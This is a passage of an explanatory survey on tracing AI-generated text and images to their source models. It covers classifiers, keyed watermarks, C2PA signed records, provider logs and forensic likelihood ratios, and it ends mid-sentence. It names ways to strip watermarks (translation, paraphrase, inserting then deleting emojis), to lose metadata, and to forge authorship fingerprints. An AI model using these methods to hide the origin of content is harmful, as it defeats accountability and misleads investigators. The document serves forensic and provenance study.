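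In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an image generated from a model's written description can be traced back to that model. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each describe the same 10,000 pictures using three different prompts, for 30,000 descriptions per model. A classifier that read the descriptions named the right model 99.7% of the time. They then gave the descriptions to several image generators and trained another classifier to name the text model from the generated images. Its best accuracy was 49.9%, on images from FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

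The same kind of network reached 76.7% at telling apart collections of real images of similar size, so a weak classifier doesn't explain the drop. People in groups of 15 also did worse with pictures, naming the right model for only 41.6% of them, compared with 78.4% of descriptions. A classifier's accuracy rose only to 53.0% when it was given the three candidate descriptions along with the picture and had to pick the one that had produced it.

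Tao and colleagues also looked for where the information is lost. An image generator first uses a text encoder to convert the description into numbers. A simple classifier could identify the text model from those numbers alone 99.7% of the time with one common encoder and 94.1% with another. So most of the loss must happen later, when the generator draws the picture.

The generated images often lacked the details that set the descriptions apart. Gemini used an average of 5.2 basic colour words per description, compared with 2.1 for GPT-4o. A language model judge rated Gemini's description the most detailed of the three 84% of the time. But the images had similar amounts of detail. In one example, the description specified a view from above, but the image showed the scene at eye level.

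The little that survived seems to depend more on what the descriptions mentioned than on how they were worded. When Tao and colleagues reduced each description to keywords before generating the picture, accuracy was 43.2%, still about three-fifths of the original advantage over guessing. A generator that followed its instructions more closely would preserve more of the text model's choices in the picture. The text models in this experiment date from 2024, so current systems may give different results.

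An investigator who examines the pixels will therefore tend to identify the image generator and miss the model that wrote the description of what the picture should show. If the complaint is about the content, such as an invented scene at a real event, that description is more useful evidence, and the service may have logged it.

Without such a log, a collection of pictures would be better evidence than a single picture. Suppose a classifier picks the correct text model out of three for 50% of pictures, and its errors are independent and split evenly between the other two. If the same text model was behind 50 pictures from one account, the classifier's most common answer would be right more than 95% of the time.

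## What marks and records made at generation time add

Most of the methods described so far rely on traces left unintentionally. A provider can also create evidence when its model generates an output, by watermarking the words or pixels, attaching a signed record to the file, or keeping a log. This evidence can identify a source without a list of rival candidates, but only if the provider cooperates and enough of the evidence survives editing.

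### How a keyed text watermark works

Xie, Siddeek and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking*, describe a common design. Before each token, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. The program then multiplies the weight of every favoured token by a fixed factor. If the favoured tokens had a total probability F and the factor is 3, their new probability is

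3F / (3F + 1 − F)

If the tokens a watermark favours have a combined probability of 50%, the watermark raises it to 75%. But when the model gives a 99% probability to a token that isn't favoured, such as "4" after "2 + 2 =", the favoured tokens have a combined probability of 1%, which rises only to about 3%. The watermark is therefore weak in code and short factual answers, where the model has little choice of words.

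A detector with the same key recreates the split at each position and counts the favoured tokens. It doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities, which a likelihood test does. If half the vocabulary is favoured, a text of n tokens without the watermark should contain about n/2 favoured tokens. The z-score measures how far the actual count G exceeds this, in standard deviations:

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

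If 75% of the tokens in a 200-token watermarked text are favoured, it has 150 of them, 50 more than expected by chance, which gives a z-score of 50/7.07, or about 7.1. About one in 32,000 unmarked texts would exceed a threshold of 4. In theory, this rate is the same whether a person or an unlisted model wrote the text, because neither knows the key. Style classifiers and image fingerprints don't limit false matches from unknown sources in this way.

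### How editing dilutes the mark

If an editor replaces half of the 200 tokens with unmarked ones, the remaining 100 still contain about 75 favoured tokens, and the new 100 contain about 50 by chance. The total is 125, so z falls to about 3.5, below the threshold.

| Tokens still marked | Favoured tokens in 200 | z-score | Length needed for a z-score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 7.1 | 64 tokens |
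| 50% | 125 | 3.5 | 256 tokens |
| 25% | 112.5 | 1.8 | 1,024 tokens |

Halving the share of marked tokens quadruples the text length needed for detection. This calculation uses average scores, so a 256-token text with half its tokens replaced would reach the detection threshold only about half the time. Reaching it 95% of the time would take about 490 tokens.

Scattered edits do more damage than this, because the split at each position depends on earlier tokens. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, note that if the split depends on the previous m tokens, one changed token can disturb m + 1 positions. With m = 4, randomly replacing 20% of the tokens leaves only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of positions intact. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, note that a developer can instead use the same split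 at every position, which helps the mark survive editing but makes it easier to reverse-engineer.

Model A drafted the press statement, which has about 500 tokens, and model B polished it. Suppose both models use watermarks like the one above, each with its own key.

- With a fixed split, 53% of the tokens still carry A's mark, and A's z-score is about 6.0.
- With a split that depends on four previous tokens, only 22% of positions still carry A's mark, and the z-score is about 2.4.
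- B chose 20% of the tokens, and nobody edited the text afterwards, so the context of B's choices is intact under either design. B's z-score is about 2.2.

When model B polishes model A's text, B generates every word but mostly copies, so a detector could find A's mark or neither model's mark, depending on the design. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when Claude only proofreads a text, the watermark has just a handful of corrections to attach to. In a translation, the model chooses every word, so Claude's translation of a person's essay would carry Claude's mark even though the content is human.

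### Using separate keys to name separate models

A developer who gives each model its own key can identify which model generated a text by finding which key produces a high z-score. Nemecek and colleagues also describe multi-bit watermarks, which carry a short message, such as a model version or an account identifier.

Testing more keys raises the risk of false attribution. If each test has a false positive rate of 1%, an unmarked text has a 9.6% chance of matching at least one of ten unrelated keys and a 63% chance of matching at least one of 100. To keep the overall rate at 1% with 100 keys, each test must have a rate of only 0.01%. That raises the z-score threshold from 2.3 to 3.7, so a text with the same share of marked tokens must be about two and a half times as long to reach it.

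According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, anyone checking content for watermarks currently has to try each provider's system in turn. Each extra check increases the chance of a false match. If 20 detectors each had a false positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, about 18% of unmarked texts would match at least one.

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) tested a different kind of key, a random vector added to a model's internal activity while it generated text. Each copy of the model had its own vector. They then ran the text through the same model and used a classifier to identify which vector had been added. The classifier's F1 score was 99.1% with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, but the task became harder as they added copies. The method resisted paraphrasing better than a watermark based on favoured tokens, but that test only covered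 telling marked text from human text. It doesn't show that the copy that wrote a text can still be identified after paraphrasing.

### Watermarks already in use

Several large providers now watermark text. *TextSeal2* (2026) lists SynthID-Text in Google's Gemini, a watermark in Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's textGrain. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

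SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. The model samples several candidates from its usual probabilities, and the key and preceding tokens give each candidate a pseudorandom value. Candidates compete in pairs, the higher value wins each round, and the last one left becomes the next token. The detector averages the values of the tokens in a text, and the average should be unusually high if the watermark is present. If all the candidates are the same token, the tournament can't affect the choice. In one configuration, the tournament doesn't change the overall probability of any single response, so the watermark shouldn't make the writing worse.

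Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text in this configuration on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 39% of 200-token prose passages from each model, and 59% of Gemma's 400-token passages and 56% of Llama's. On code, its AUROC was 0.55 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama, close to guessing. Watermarking changed the prose no more than a new random seed did. These results may not apply to Gemini or Claude, whose settings are secret. A detector trained for the task might also do better than the simple average used in this test.

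OpenAI has published better figures for its own system, textGrain. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, also at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics. The difference from the SynthID-Text results may come from the models, texts or detectors, so it doesn't show which watermark is better.

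OpenAI also measured how replacing words with synonyms affects detection in 400-token texts. Detection fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced, and to 17% when 25% were, according to Jeong (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. If the detector's scores are roughly normal with a constant spread, the signal fell to about 73% and 37% of its original strength. This drop is much larger than the share of words replaced, and is about what we would expect if each replacement disturbed three positions.

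Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that some heavily edited texts would remain detectable with another watermark, Gumbel-max, but not with textGrain. As text length n grows, they let the share of marked positions shrink like n^(−p) and the model's freedom to choose words shrink like n^(−q). A basic version of textGrain is detectable only if p + q < 1/2, while Gumbel-max requires only 2p + q < 1. If q is 0.4, p must be below 0.1 for textGrain but only below 0.3 for Gumbel-max. The result applies to very long texts, so it doesn't predict detection rates for a press statement.

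In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist whose 2022 proposal led to this family of watermarks, describes several easy ways to remove them, including translating a text between English and French, paraphrasing it with an open model, or asking for emojis between the words and then deleting them. Deleting the emojis works because they were part of the context when the model chose each word. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also turn the watermark off.

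A positive result from Claude's detector shows only that Claude was probably involved. According to Anthropic, the detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. It also can't show whether another company's model contributed, because that model would have a different key. OpenAI's detector similarly checks only for an OpenAI watermark. Neither company lets the general public use its text detector.

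*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that images are easier to watermark than text because they leave a generator many more choices. Small changes to many pixels can carry a strong signal without being visible. Rijo reports that OpenAI has added the image version of SynthID to its images since May 2026. A SynthID mark on an image therefore no longer shows that the image came from Google, unless the detector can tell the two companies' marks apart. Diffusion editors can also weaken image watermarks.

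### Locating edits and estimating the marked share

A watermark can also help show where someone changed a text. Xie and colleagues divided the vocabulary into two sets and made a model strongly prefer to alternate between them. Replacing a word can break the alternation, leaving two words from the same set side by side. The detector slides a short window along the text and flags places where the pattern fails.

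To test this, they generated 139 watermarked texts of 100 tokens and had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn each into misinformation by changing at most six words. People who checked 50 of the edited texts found clear misinformation in 90%. The detector's accuracy was 81.4% when one token had changed, 90.9% for two and 91.7% for three to nine.

In these figures, an edit counts as found if the detector flagged a position within three tokens of it. The threshold allowed false alarms near about 10% of unedited positions, so random flags at that rate would find about 10% of edits. The two-set pattern misses some deletions, since removing two neighbouring words leaves the alternation intact. Xie and colleagues found that a longer pattern with four sets catches more of these deletions. But strongly favouring certain sets makes the writing less natural, and the method doesn't identify the editor.

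An investigator may want to know how much of a text of mixed authorship still carries a mark. Li, Wen and colleagues prove that this share can't be determined from a count of favoured tokens when the model's probabilities are unknown. For example, suppose 50% of tokens in unmarked text are favoured. If a text has 62.5% favoured tokens, half of it could carry a mark that favours 75% of tokens, or all of it could carry a weaker mark that favours 62.5%.

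They also prove that, under mild conditions, it can be determined for watermarks that give each token a continuous score, such as Gumbel-max. In Gumbel-max, the key assigns each possible token a random number U between 0 and 1, and the model picks the token with the highest value of ln(U)/P, where P is the token's probability. This preserves the model's probabilities on average but tends to pick tokens with a high U.

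Suppose the model always chooses between two equally likely words. An unmarked word has a 10% chance of having a U below 0.1, but a marked word has only a 1% chance, because both candidates must have a U that low. If 5.5% of a text's words have a U below 0.1, about half of all the words are marked, since 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. Real probabilities vary from word to word, but very low U values still come mostly from unmarked words. *Sample Complexities of Estimating Gumbel--Max Watermark Proportions* (2026) examines how much text such an estimate needs, and whether reducing each word to its U value discards useful information.

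He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, calculate a minimum for the share of tokens that carry the watermark, instead of a single estimate. A reader can apply their method to the whole document or to any set of passages. Readers tend to select the passages that look most suspicious, and choosing the highest scores makes the results of an ordinary test look more certain than they are. The method allows for this selection by guaranteeing, at a chosen confidence level, that all the minimums are correct at once, if unmarked tokens behave as the watermark's design assumes.

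They demonstrated it on a 5,454-token review of a database failure. Qwen3.5 9B wrote three watermarked analyses, which they placed among excerpts from a human report. The same model, with its watermark off, then edited the analyses, changing at most 3% of the tokens. The edited analyses contained 2,095 tokens. After they removed repeated contexts, which reuse the same random numbers, 2,008 positions in the document still carried the mark.

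An investigator could apply the method to the press statement's paragraph on costs, first with A's key and then with B's. A high minimum for A would show that much of the wording came from A. A minimum of zero would be uninformative, because a token that A wrote loses its mark when someone changes the words before it. Even a high minimum wouldn't show who supplied the false figure, because the figure could be one of the unmarked tokens.

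### Signed records under the C2PA standard

A file can also carry an explicit record of its history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for such records, which it calls Content Credentials. OpenAI says it began adding them to DALL-E 3 images in 2024, and Anthropic attaches them to supported files that Claude makes or processes.

The core of the record is a manifest, a set of statements that the software's maker signs cryptographically. The signature covers the statements and a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing the statements invalidates the signature, and changing the pixels changes the hash. Anyone can check both without a secret key, which makes the record easier to verify than a watermark.

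The most important statements for edited images are action entries and ingredient records. An action entry records what happened to the file, such as creation, cropping or editing. It can also include the time, the software used and whether a generative model produced the content. An ingredient record identifies an earlier file that went into the current one and records whether it was the starting picture or a part added later. It can also include the earlier file's own manifest.

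Suppose generator A makes a portrait and editor B replaces the hat. If both support the standard, B's manifest contains an action entry for the edit and an ingredient record for the portrait, and the ingredient record includes A's manifest. An investigator can then see that A made the portrait and B edited it afterward. Investigators often can't infer that order from the pixels.

A provenance record can be vague or incomplete. Anthropic's credential shows that Claude made or processed a file, but doesn't distinguish creating the file from converting its format. A valid signature proves who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its entries are true or cover every edit. If someone edits an image in a program that doesn't support the standard, the program may drop the record or leave one that no longer matches the image.

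The record is also easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways to strip a file's metadata. A platform that removes metadata from uploads deletes the action entries, the ingredient records and the signature, although the picture may look the same. The standard allows a watermark to point to a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere, but this works only if someone kept a copy and the watermark survives.

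A missing record therefore proves very little. The image could come from an ordinary camera, from a generator that doesn't support the standard, or from one that does, if a platform later deleted the record. A missing watermark also proves little, because the passage may be short or heavily edited, or the model may not add watermarks.

### Provider logs and matching against stored outputs

Stripping marks from a file or rewriting a text doesn't change the provider's log. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), in its account of the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content, describes logging as recording each instance of content generation. A useful entry would include the exact model version, the time, the prompt and the output. It could settle questions that are hard to answer from style, such as which of two model versions from the same company wrote a text.

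To find the right entry, a provider can search its stored outputs for word sequences that also appear in the disputed text. Suppose it uses eight-word sequences. The officer left about 267 words of A's draft unchanged, and they contain about 260 such sequences. Model B then replaced one word in five at random, so each sequence has a 0.8⁸, or 17%, chance of surviving. About 44 should survive, which would be strong evidence unless most are stock phrases. By comparison, A's watermark had a z-score of only 2.4 on the same text if its split depended on four earlier tokens.

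Heavier edits leave fewer sequences to match. If B had replaced half the words at random, only about one sequence would survive. A provider could search for similar meaning instead, but many users ask for similar texts, so a larger log would contain more misleading near-matches. A match also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because the model may have repeated something the user pasted into the prompt. The prompt and the time of the request help to tell the two cases apart.

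If both providers kept logs of the press statement, an investigator could reconstruct almost all of its history:

1. A's log contains the original draft.
2. B's log contains the version that the officer pasted in. Comparing it with A's draft shows what changed between the two models.
3. B's log also contains the polished version, so comparing it with the pasted text shows exactly what B changed.
4. Comparing the polished version with the published statement shows any later edits.

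If the false figure is absent from A's draft but present in the text pasted into B, it was added after A's draft and before B's polishing. The officer probably added it, although a colleague or a third model could have. Logs can't resolve this if the work took place in a private document or on a model running on someone's own computer.

To trace a few outputs this way, the provider has to keep everyone's outputs and often their prompts, which may include medical questions, legal drafts and confidential business plans. The provider could store hashes of word sequences instead, so that employees couldn't simply read the texts. But anyone able to search the hashes could still test whether a particular document had passed through the service, and the provider would lose the prompts needed to understand how it got there. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the code requires logging to be secure and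 protect privacy but doesn't specify in detail how.

A watermark can avoid this drawback because it doesn't have to identify the user. Anthropic states that Claude's watermark can't be traced to a person, organization or conversation. Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders can't confirm this, because a provider could secretly use a different key for each customer without changing how the text looks.

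### When creators disagree with the record

Even an accurate history may not match people's views of who contributed what. Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Shaped What* using Roop, an image editor that records each region's history. Twenty participants edited images both by starting their own edits and by responding to suggestions from GPT-4o. An image model made the changes in both cases. Before seeing Roop's record, participants marked what they thought they and the AI had contributed.

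The record was a heat map, with warmer colours for regions where a participant and the AI had interacted more. Pointing at a region showed the suggestions, the participant's responses and the options they had previewed. Edits that participants started themselves with a brush automatically received the highest score.

Participants generally credited themselves with directing a change and the AI with deciding its visual details, so both could deserve credit for the same region. Fourteen of the 20 rated their own contribution lower when the AI had suggested what to edit. Reviewing the history reminded participants of steps they had forgotten, but it didn't always change whom they credited.

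Some disagreements were about the heat map's scoring. In others, participants agreed that the recorded actions had happened but disagreed about how much they should count. For example, two people could leave similar records if each rejected several suggestions before accepting one. One might have been correcting the AI until it produced an image they already had in mind, while the other might have been exploring the AI's ideas. An AI suggestion could also inspire a later edit that the record attributed entirely to the person.

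The study was small, and participants divided credit between themselves and AI in general, not between particular models. A log can show which model produced a change even when people disagree about credit. But to turn that log into a percentage of authorship, someone has to decide how much to value an idea, an instruction, a selection and the finished pixels.

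## How strong the evidence is that a classifier provides

When a text has no watermark, signed record or log, a classifier's output may be the only evidence of its source. Suppose a classifier attributes a disputed text to model A, and the classifier's makers report an accuracy of 98%. That figure is the share of texts with known sources that the classifier labeled correctly, and it can differ from the chance that A wrote the disputed text. That chance also depends on how likely A was to be the source before anyone ran the classifier, and on how often the classifier attributes a text to A when something else wrote it.

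### From accuracy to a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio compares the classifier's hits with its mistakes:

likelihood ratio = (chance that it names A if A wrote the text) / (chance that it names A if another source did)

A ratio of 10 means that the answer "A" is ten times as probable if A is the source as it is if A isn't. A ratio of 1 means that the answer is no help, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against A. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that A is the source:

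odds before the test × likelihood ratio = odds after the test

Suppose a press office uses seven models, and model A drafts one in 20 of its statements. The odds that A drafted any particular statement are 1 to 19. Suppose also that the office's classifier is as accurate as the word-frequency classifier that Armstrong tested on seven models, which was right for 98.7% of original texts. If the 1.3% of errors are spread evenly over the six wrong models, the classifier attributes 0.217% of the other models' texts to A. The likelihood ratio is 98.7/0.217, or about 455. Multiplying 1/19 by 455 gives odds of about 24 to 1, or a probability of 96%, that A drafted a statement the classifier attributes to it.

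After paraphrasing, the classifier was right for 53.1% of texts. By the same reasoning, it attributes 7.8% of the other models' texts to A, so the ratio is about 6.8 and the probability that a text attributed to A is really A's is 26%. Of 2,000 paraphrased statements, A drafted 100, and the classifier attributes 53 of them to A. It also attributes to A about 149 of the 1,900 statements that the other models drafted. A therefore drafted only 53 of the 202 statements attributed to it, or 26%.

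| Version of the text | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Probability that A is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 455 | 96% |
| Round-trip translation | 96.7% | 176 | 90% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% | 6.8 | 26% |
| Rewrite meant to obscure the source | 46.9% | 5.3 | 22% |
| Style transfer | 29.0% | 2.5 | 11% |

Armstrong's neural network correctly identified the source of only 9.4% of style-transferred texts, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.62. If the network attributes such a text to model A, the probability that A is the source falls from 5% to 3%.

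One can also work out how well the classifier would have to perform to give a chosen level of certainty, again starting from 1 in 20.

| Probability wanted | Likelihood ratio needed | Accuracy needed with seven models | Highest possible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 76.0% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 361 | 98.4% | 0.28% |
| 99% | 1,881 | 99.7% | 0.05% |

The last column applies to any test for one named model. A test can catch at most 100% of A's texts, so its ratio can't exceed 1 divided by its false positive rate, or 100 at the commonly reported rate of 1%. If the probability that a text came from A was 1 in 20 before the test, a positive result would raise it to only 84%, even if the test caught every text by A.

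Measuring such low rates takes many edited texts. If a test makes no false attributions in n texts, its makers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.28% would take about 1,080 texts from other sources, all edited like the disputed one. Human editing cost $8 per text for Triospect, so editing that many would cost about $8,700. The 99% target would take about 5,600 texts and $45,000.

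Radvand and colleagues argue that a low measured error rate isn't enough for high-stakes decisions, because the people affected also need a basis for the attribution that they can inspect and an explicit limit on errors. Their test provides such a limit only for unedited text.

### How the starting odds change the answer

The same classifier result can mean very different things depending on how likely A was beforehand. In the table, only that probability changes, while the two ratios from Armstrong's figures stay the same.

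| Chance that A was the source before the test | After "A" on an original text | After "A" on a paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.8% | 87% |
| 1 in 7 | 98.7% | 53.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 96% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 0.7% |

"98.7% accurate" means "98.7% likely to be the source" in the special case where the source must be one of the seven models, each had a 1 in 7 chance of being the source beforehand, and the classifier's errors are spread evenly.

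An investigator might base the starting odds on invoices or on which models the staff can use. With an anonymous post, there is no such information, and two reasonable people could start from 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000. They would then reach different conclusions even if they agreed on how strong the classifier's evidence was.

For this reason, forensic scientists try to keep the strength of the evidence separate from the conclusion. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024), a paper on human authorship, explains that an expert can't calculate the final odds without knowing what the judge or jury already believes. An expert on the press statement would therefore report the 6.8 and leave whoever decides the case to work out the 26%. An editor who both runs the classifier and decides the case should say what starting odds they used.

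A ratio of 6.8 means that the classifier's answer is 6.8 times as probable if A wrote the text as if A didn't. Reading it to mean that A is 6.8 times as likely to have written the text as not is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, includes a standard explanation of this difference for experts to put in their reports.

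### Errors that favour one model

The calculations so far have assumed that errors are spread evenly, but real classifiers tend to confuse particular models, often related ones. Suppose that, after paraphrasing, the classifier answers "A" whenever it misclassifies one of model C's texts. It then names A for 46.9% of C's texts and 53.1% of A's own. The ratio for A against C is only 1.1, so the answer "A" provides almost no evidence about which of the two wrote the text.

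The choice of alternatives can also make evidence look stronger than it is. In one of Armstrong's tests, the classifier had "human" as an eighth option and recognised every human paragraph. Suppose half of the alternative sources in the paraphrase example were human writers whose texts the classifier never mistook for A's. The ratio would double to 13.6, but the classifier would be no better at telling A from the other six models. The Regulator's guidance warns of a similar problem when the alternative is simply that the accusation is false, because that alternative tends to give the highest ratio.

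*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) recommends that experts tell the court which alternative sources they considered. These sources are called the relevant population, meaning the group that the speaker would come from if the suspect isn't the speaker. For the press statement, the relevant population might be the models that the office's staff could have used to write the first draft.

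### When the source isn't on the list

An unlisted source can undermine even the 98.7% result. Suppose an investigator gives A a 5% chance of being the source, the six other listed models a combined 75%, and an unlisted model the remaining 20%. The text is unedited, and the classifier names A.

If the classifier attributes the unlisted model's texts evenly to its seven listed models, one in seven goes to A, and the probability that A is the source falls from 96% to 62%. If the unlisted model's texts resemble A's, and the classifier attributes 80% of them to A, the probability falls to 23%. That rate is realistic, because Sun and colleagues' classifier attributed about 80% of the texts from Grok, which was unlisted, to ChatGPT. At that rate, even if the unlisted model had only a 1% chance of being the source beforehand, and the other listed models together had 94%, the probability for A would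 be 83%.

The classifier's confidence doesn't solve this problem. In a separate experiment, Armstrong used the classifier to score texts by Qwen2.5 3B. The classifier had been trained on texts by larger Qwen models, but not by this one. Armstrong warns against reading its confidence in the Qwen2.5 3B texts as a calibrated probability of their source.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An investigator might hope to strengthen the evidence by dividing a document into passages. Suppose the classifier names A for each of three paraphrased passages, and each answer has a likelihood ratio of 6.8. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 313, which would raise the probability from 5% to 94%.

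This is correct only if the errors on the three passages are independent, and they probably aren't, because the passages share a topic and a writer, and the same model paraphrased all of them. If the paraphrasing made the first passage look like A's when another model wrote it, it probably did the same to the other two. In the extreme case, where the classifier always attributes all three passages to the same model, the second and third answers add no evidence, so the ratio is still 6.8 and the probability is 26%.

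Most cases will fall in between. Suppose that after naming A for the first passage, the classifier names A for the second 90% of the time if A wrote the document, and 60% of the time if another model did. Given the first answer, the second has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5. Together, the two answers have a ratio of about 10, rather than the 46 they would have if they were independent, and the probability that A wrote the document is 35%.

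Running two classifiers on one text causes the same difficulty, because both may respond to the same phrases. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this "double-counting" and expects experts to check whether observations are independent before combining them. The simplest solution is to test the whole procedure. A classifier's makers can divide documents of known origin into passages, combine the classifier's answers as planned, and measure how often the combined result is wrong.

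### Testing the method under the conditions of the case

A ratio of 455 is correct for original texts but not for paraphrased ones, so an expert needs test results from texts like the one in dispute. For voice comparison, Morrison and colleagues recommend that test recordings match the relevant population and the recording conditions of the case, such as length and background noise. Speakers in the test must not appear in the training data. An expert who can't get suitable test results should not proceed with the analysis.

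For the press statement, this would mean collecting drafts from A and its rivals, having people rewrite a third of each, and having model B polish the results. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022), Grant also focuses on the individual case, arguing that researchers should validate procedures for answering the questions a case raises rather than validate systems in general.

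Voice experts also check whether a system's ratios are calibrated. If a system is well calibrated, a ratio of 10 really does turn up ten times as often when the named source is the right one. The usual measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for texts by A + average of log₂(1 + LR) for other texts]

LR is the likelihood ratio that the system gives each text. A system that always gives a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1. A lower Cllr is better, and a system with a Cllr above 1 is misleading enough that its users would be better off without it.

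Armstrong's figures for paraphrased texts show how much the choice of likelihood ratios matters. The answer "A" has a ratio of 6.8 for A, and any other answer has a ratio of 0.51. These ratios give a Cllr of 0.81, so the classifier provides some useful information. If an expert instead uses the ratios for original texts, which are 455 and 0.013, Cllr rises to 1.83 for the same answers to the same texts.

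*Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* found a similar effect with human writers. Its system used the frequencies of 140 common words and punctuation marks to judge whether the same person had written two Amazon reviews. The imagined court case involved one review about beauty products and another about films or television. The average Cllr was 0.78 on pairs like this, but a better 0.53 on pairs about kitchen goods and electronics, which are more similar topics. A court that saw only the second figure would trust the system too much.

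The paper then retested the system on the beauty and film pairs, this time with background and calibration data from the kitchen and electronics pairs. The system separated authors about as well as before, but the part of Cllr due to poor calibration rose from 0.04 to 0.55, which took the total to about 1.3. Using reviews on a random mixture of topics instead reduced that part only to 0.24. An investigator who doesn't know how someone edited a text therefore can't safely rely on a classifier calibrated on a general mixture of edits.

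### Reporting errors and declining to answer

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires laboratories to decide what counts as a pass before they test a method. If the method fails, they have to abandon it, or change it and reconsider the tests. They also have to consider whether repeating a test on the same data would tailor the method to that data. Where uncertainty matters, reports must explain how it affects the findings. The Code refers to accreditation guidance that suggests estimating the chances of false positives and false negatives. Version 2 of the Code lists voice comparison as a forensic activity but sets no binding requirements for it, although the field is established.

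Under the Regulator's guidance, an expert may give an exact ratio only if the data are relevant, good and plentiful. With limited data, the expert gives a range, such as "between ten and one hundred", and a phrase from a standard scale. On that scale, a ratio of 455 means the classifier's answer is "much more probable" if A is the source, while 6.8 means it is "slightly more probable". Ratios up to about 3 don't help decide the question. According to the guidance, a ratio above 1,000 is unlikely for a single observation without a relevant, high-quality dataset, so most cases won't reach the 1,881 needed for 99%.

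Sometimes an expert should report that the evidence is inconclusive. The Regulator accepts that an expert may decline to give an opinion, and the guidance includes the advice that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers". Morrison and colleagues tell experts to stop if the test results show poor calibration.

A classifier's answers can be much stronger evidence when it is allowed to abstain. On the few paraphrased texts where Armstrong's abstaining classifier gave a single name, correct names outnumbered wrong ones by about 20 to 1. If the errors were spread evenly over the seven wrong labels, which included "human", an answer of "A" would have a likelihood ratio of about 140. That would raise the probability that the text came from A from 1 in 20 to 88%, compared with 26% when the classifier had to answer every time.

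Letting the classifier abstain didn't help with style transfer, where it named the wrong model about 2.9 times as often as the right one. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 2.4, almost the same as without abstention. An investigator who doesn't know how someone edited the text can't tell which of the two ratios applies.

Good results on ordinary edits are also weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on a text that someone altered to blame another model. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, found that rewriting can make classifiers attribute a text to a wrong model that the rewriter chose, so a match in style does not prove which model wrote it.

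### Combining weak evidence with other facts

One objection is that nobody has to decide a case on style alone. Morrison and colleagues describe dismissing a likelihood ratio just because it is close to 1 as a form of the "defense attorney's fallacy". Several weak pieces of evidence can be strong together if they are independent and support the same conclusion.

The objection is sound, because weak evidence can add a lot to other evidence. Suppose an invoice and a file's timestamp are each ten times as probable if A drafted the press statement as they would be otherwise. If the probability that A drafted it starts at 1 in 20, these two facts raise it to 84%. The classifier's answer alone would be poor grounds for blaming A, but adding its ratio of 6.8 raises the probability to 97%, which cuts the remaining doubt from 16% to 3%.

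The Regulator's scale seems to conflict with this, since it treats ratios up to about 3 as no help, although three independent ratios of 3 multiply to 27. The scale is meant for ratios that experts estimate from limited data, where caution makes sense. Armstrong's two classifiers had ratios of 2.5 and 0.62 on style-transferred texts, so when an expert estimates a small ratio for an unfamiliar kind of edit, the true ratio could easily be below 1. If the true ratio in the press statement example were 0.62 instead of 6.8, the probability that A was the source would be 77%, and the classifier's answer should have made the investigator less sure of it.

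The other facts also must not have been used already to set the starting odds. If the investigator used the invoice to arrive at 1 in 20, multiplying by ten for the same invoice counts it twice. Without that factor of ten, the timestamp and the classifier's result together give a probability of 78%.

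## What accountability for AI outputs and actions would require

How certain an investigator needs to be about which model drafted a disputed text depends on who will be blamed and how much harm a mistake would do. If the investigator concludes there is an 84% chance that model A drafted it, that is enough for a journalist to ask A's developer for comment, but not for a court to convict anyone.

### How certain an accuser has to be

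A simple calculation turns the harm from mistakes into a threshold. Let p be the probability that the accused party is the right one, F the harm from a false accusation, and M the harm from letting the right party escape. Accusing does less expected harm than staying silent if (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, which means that

p > F / (F + M)

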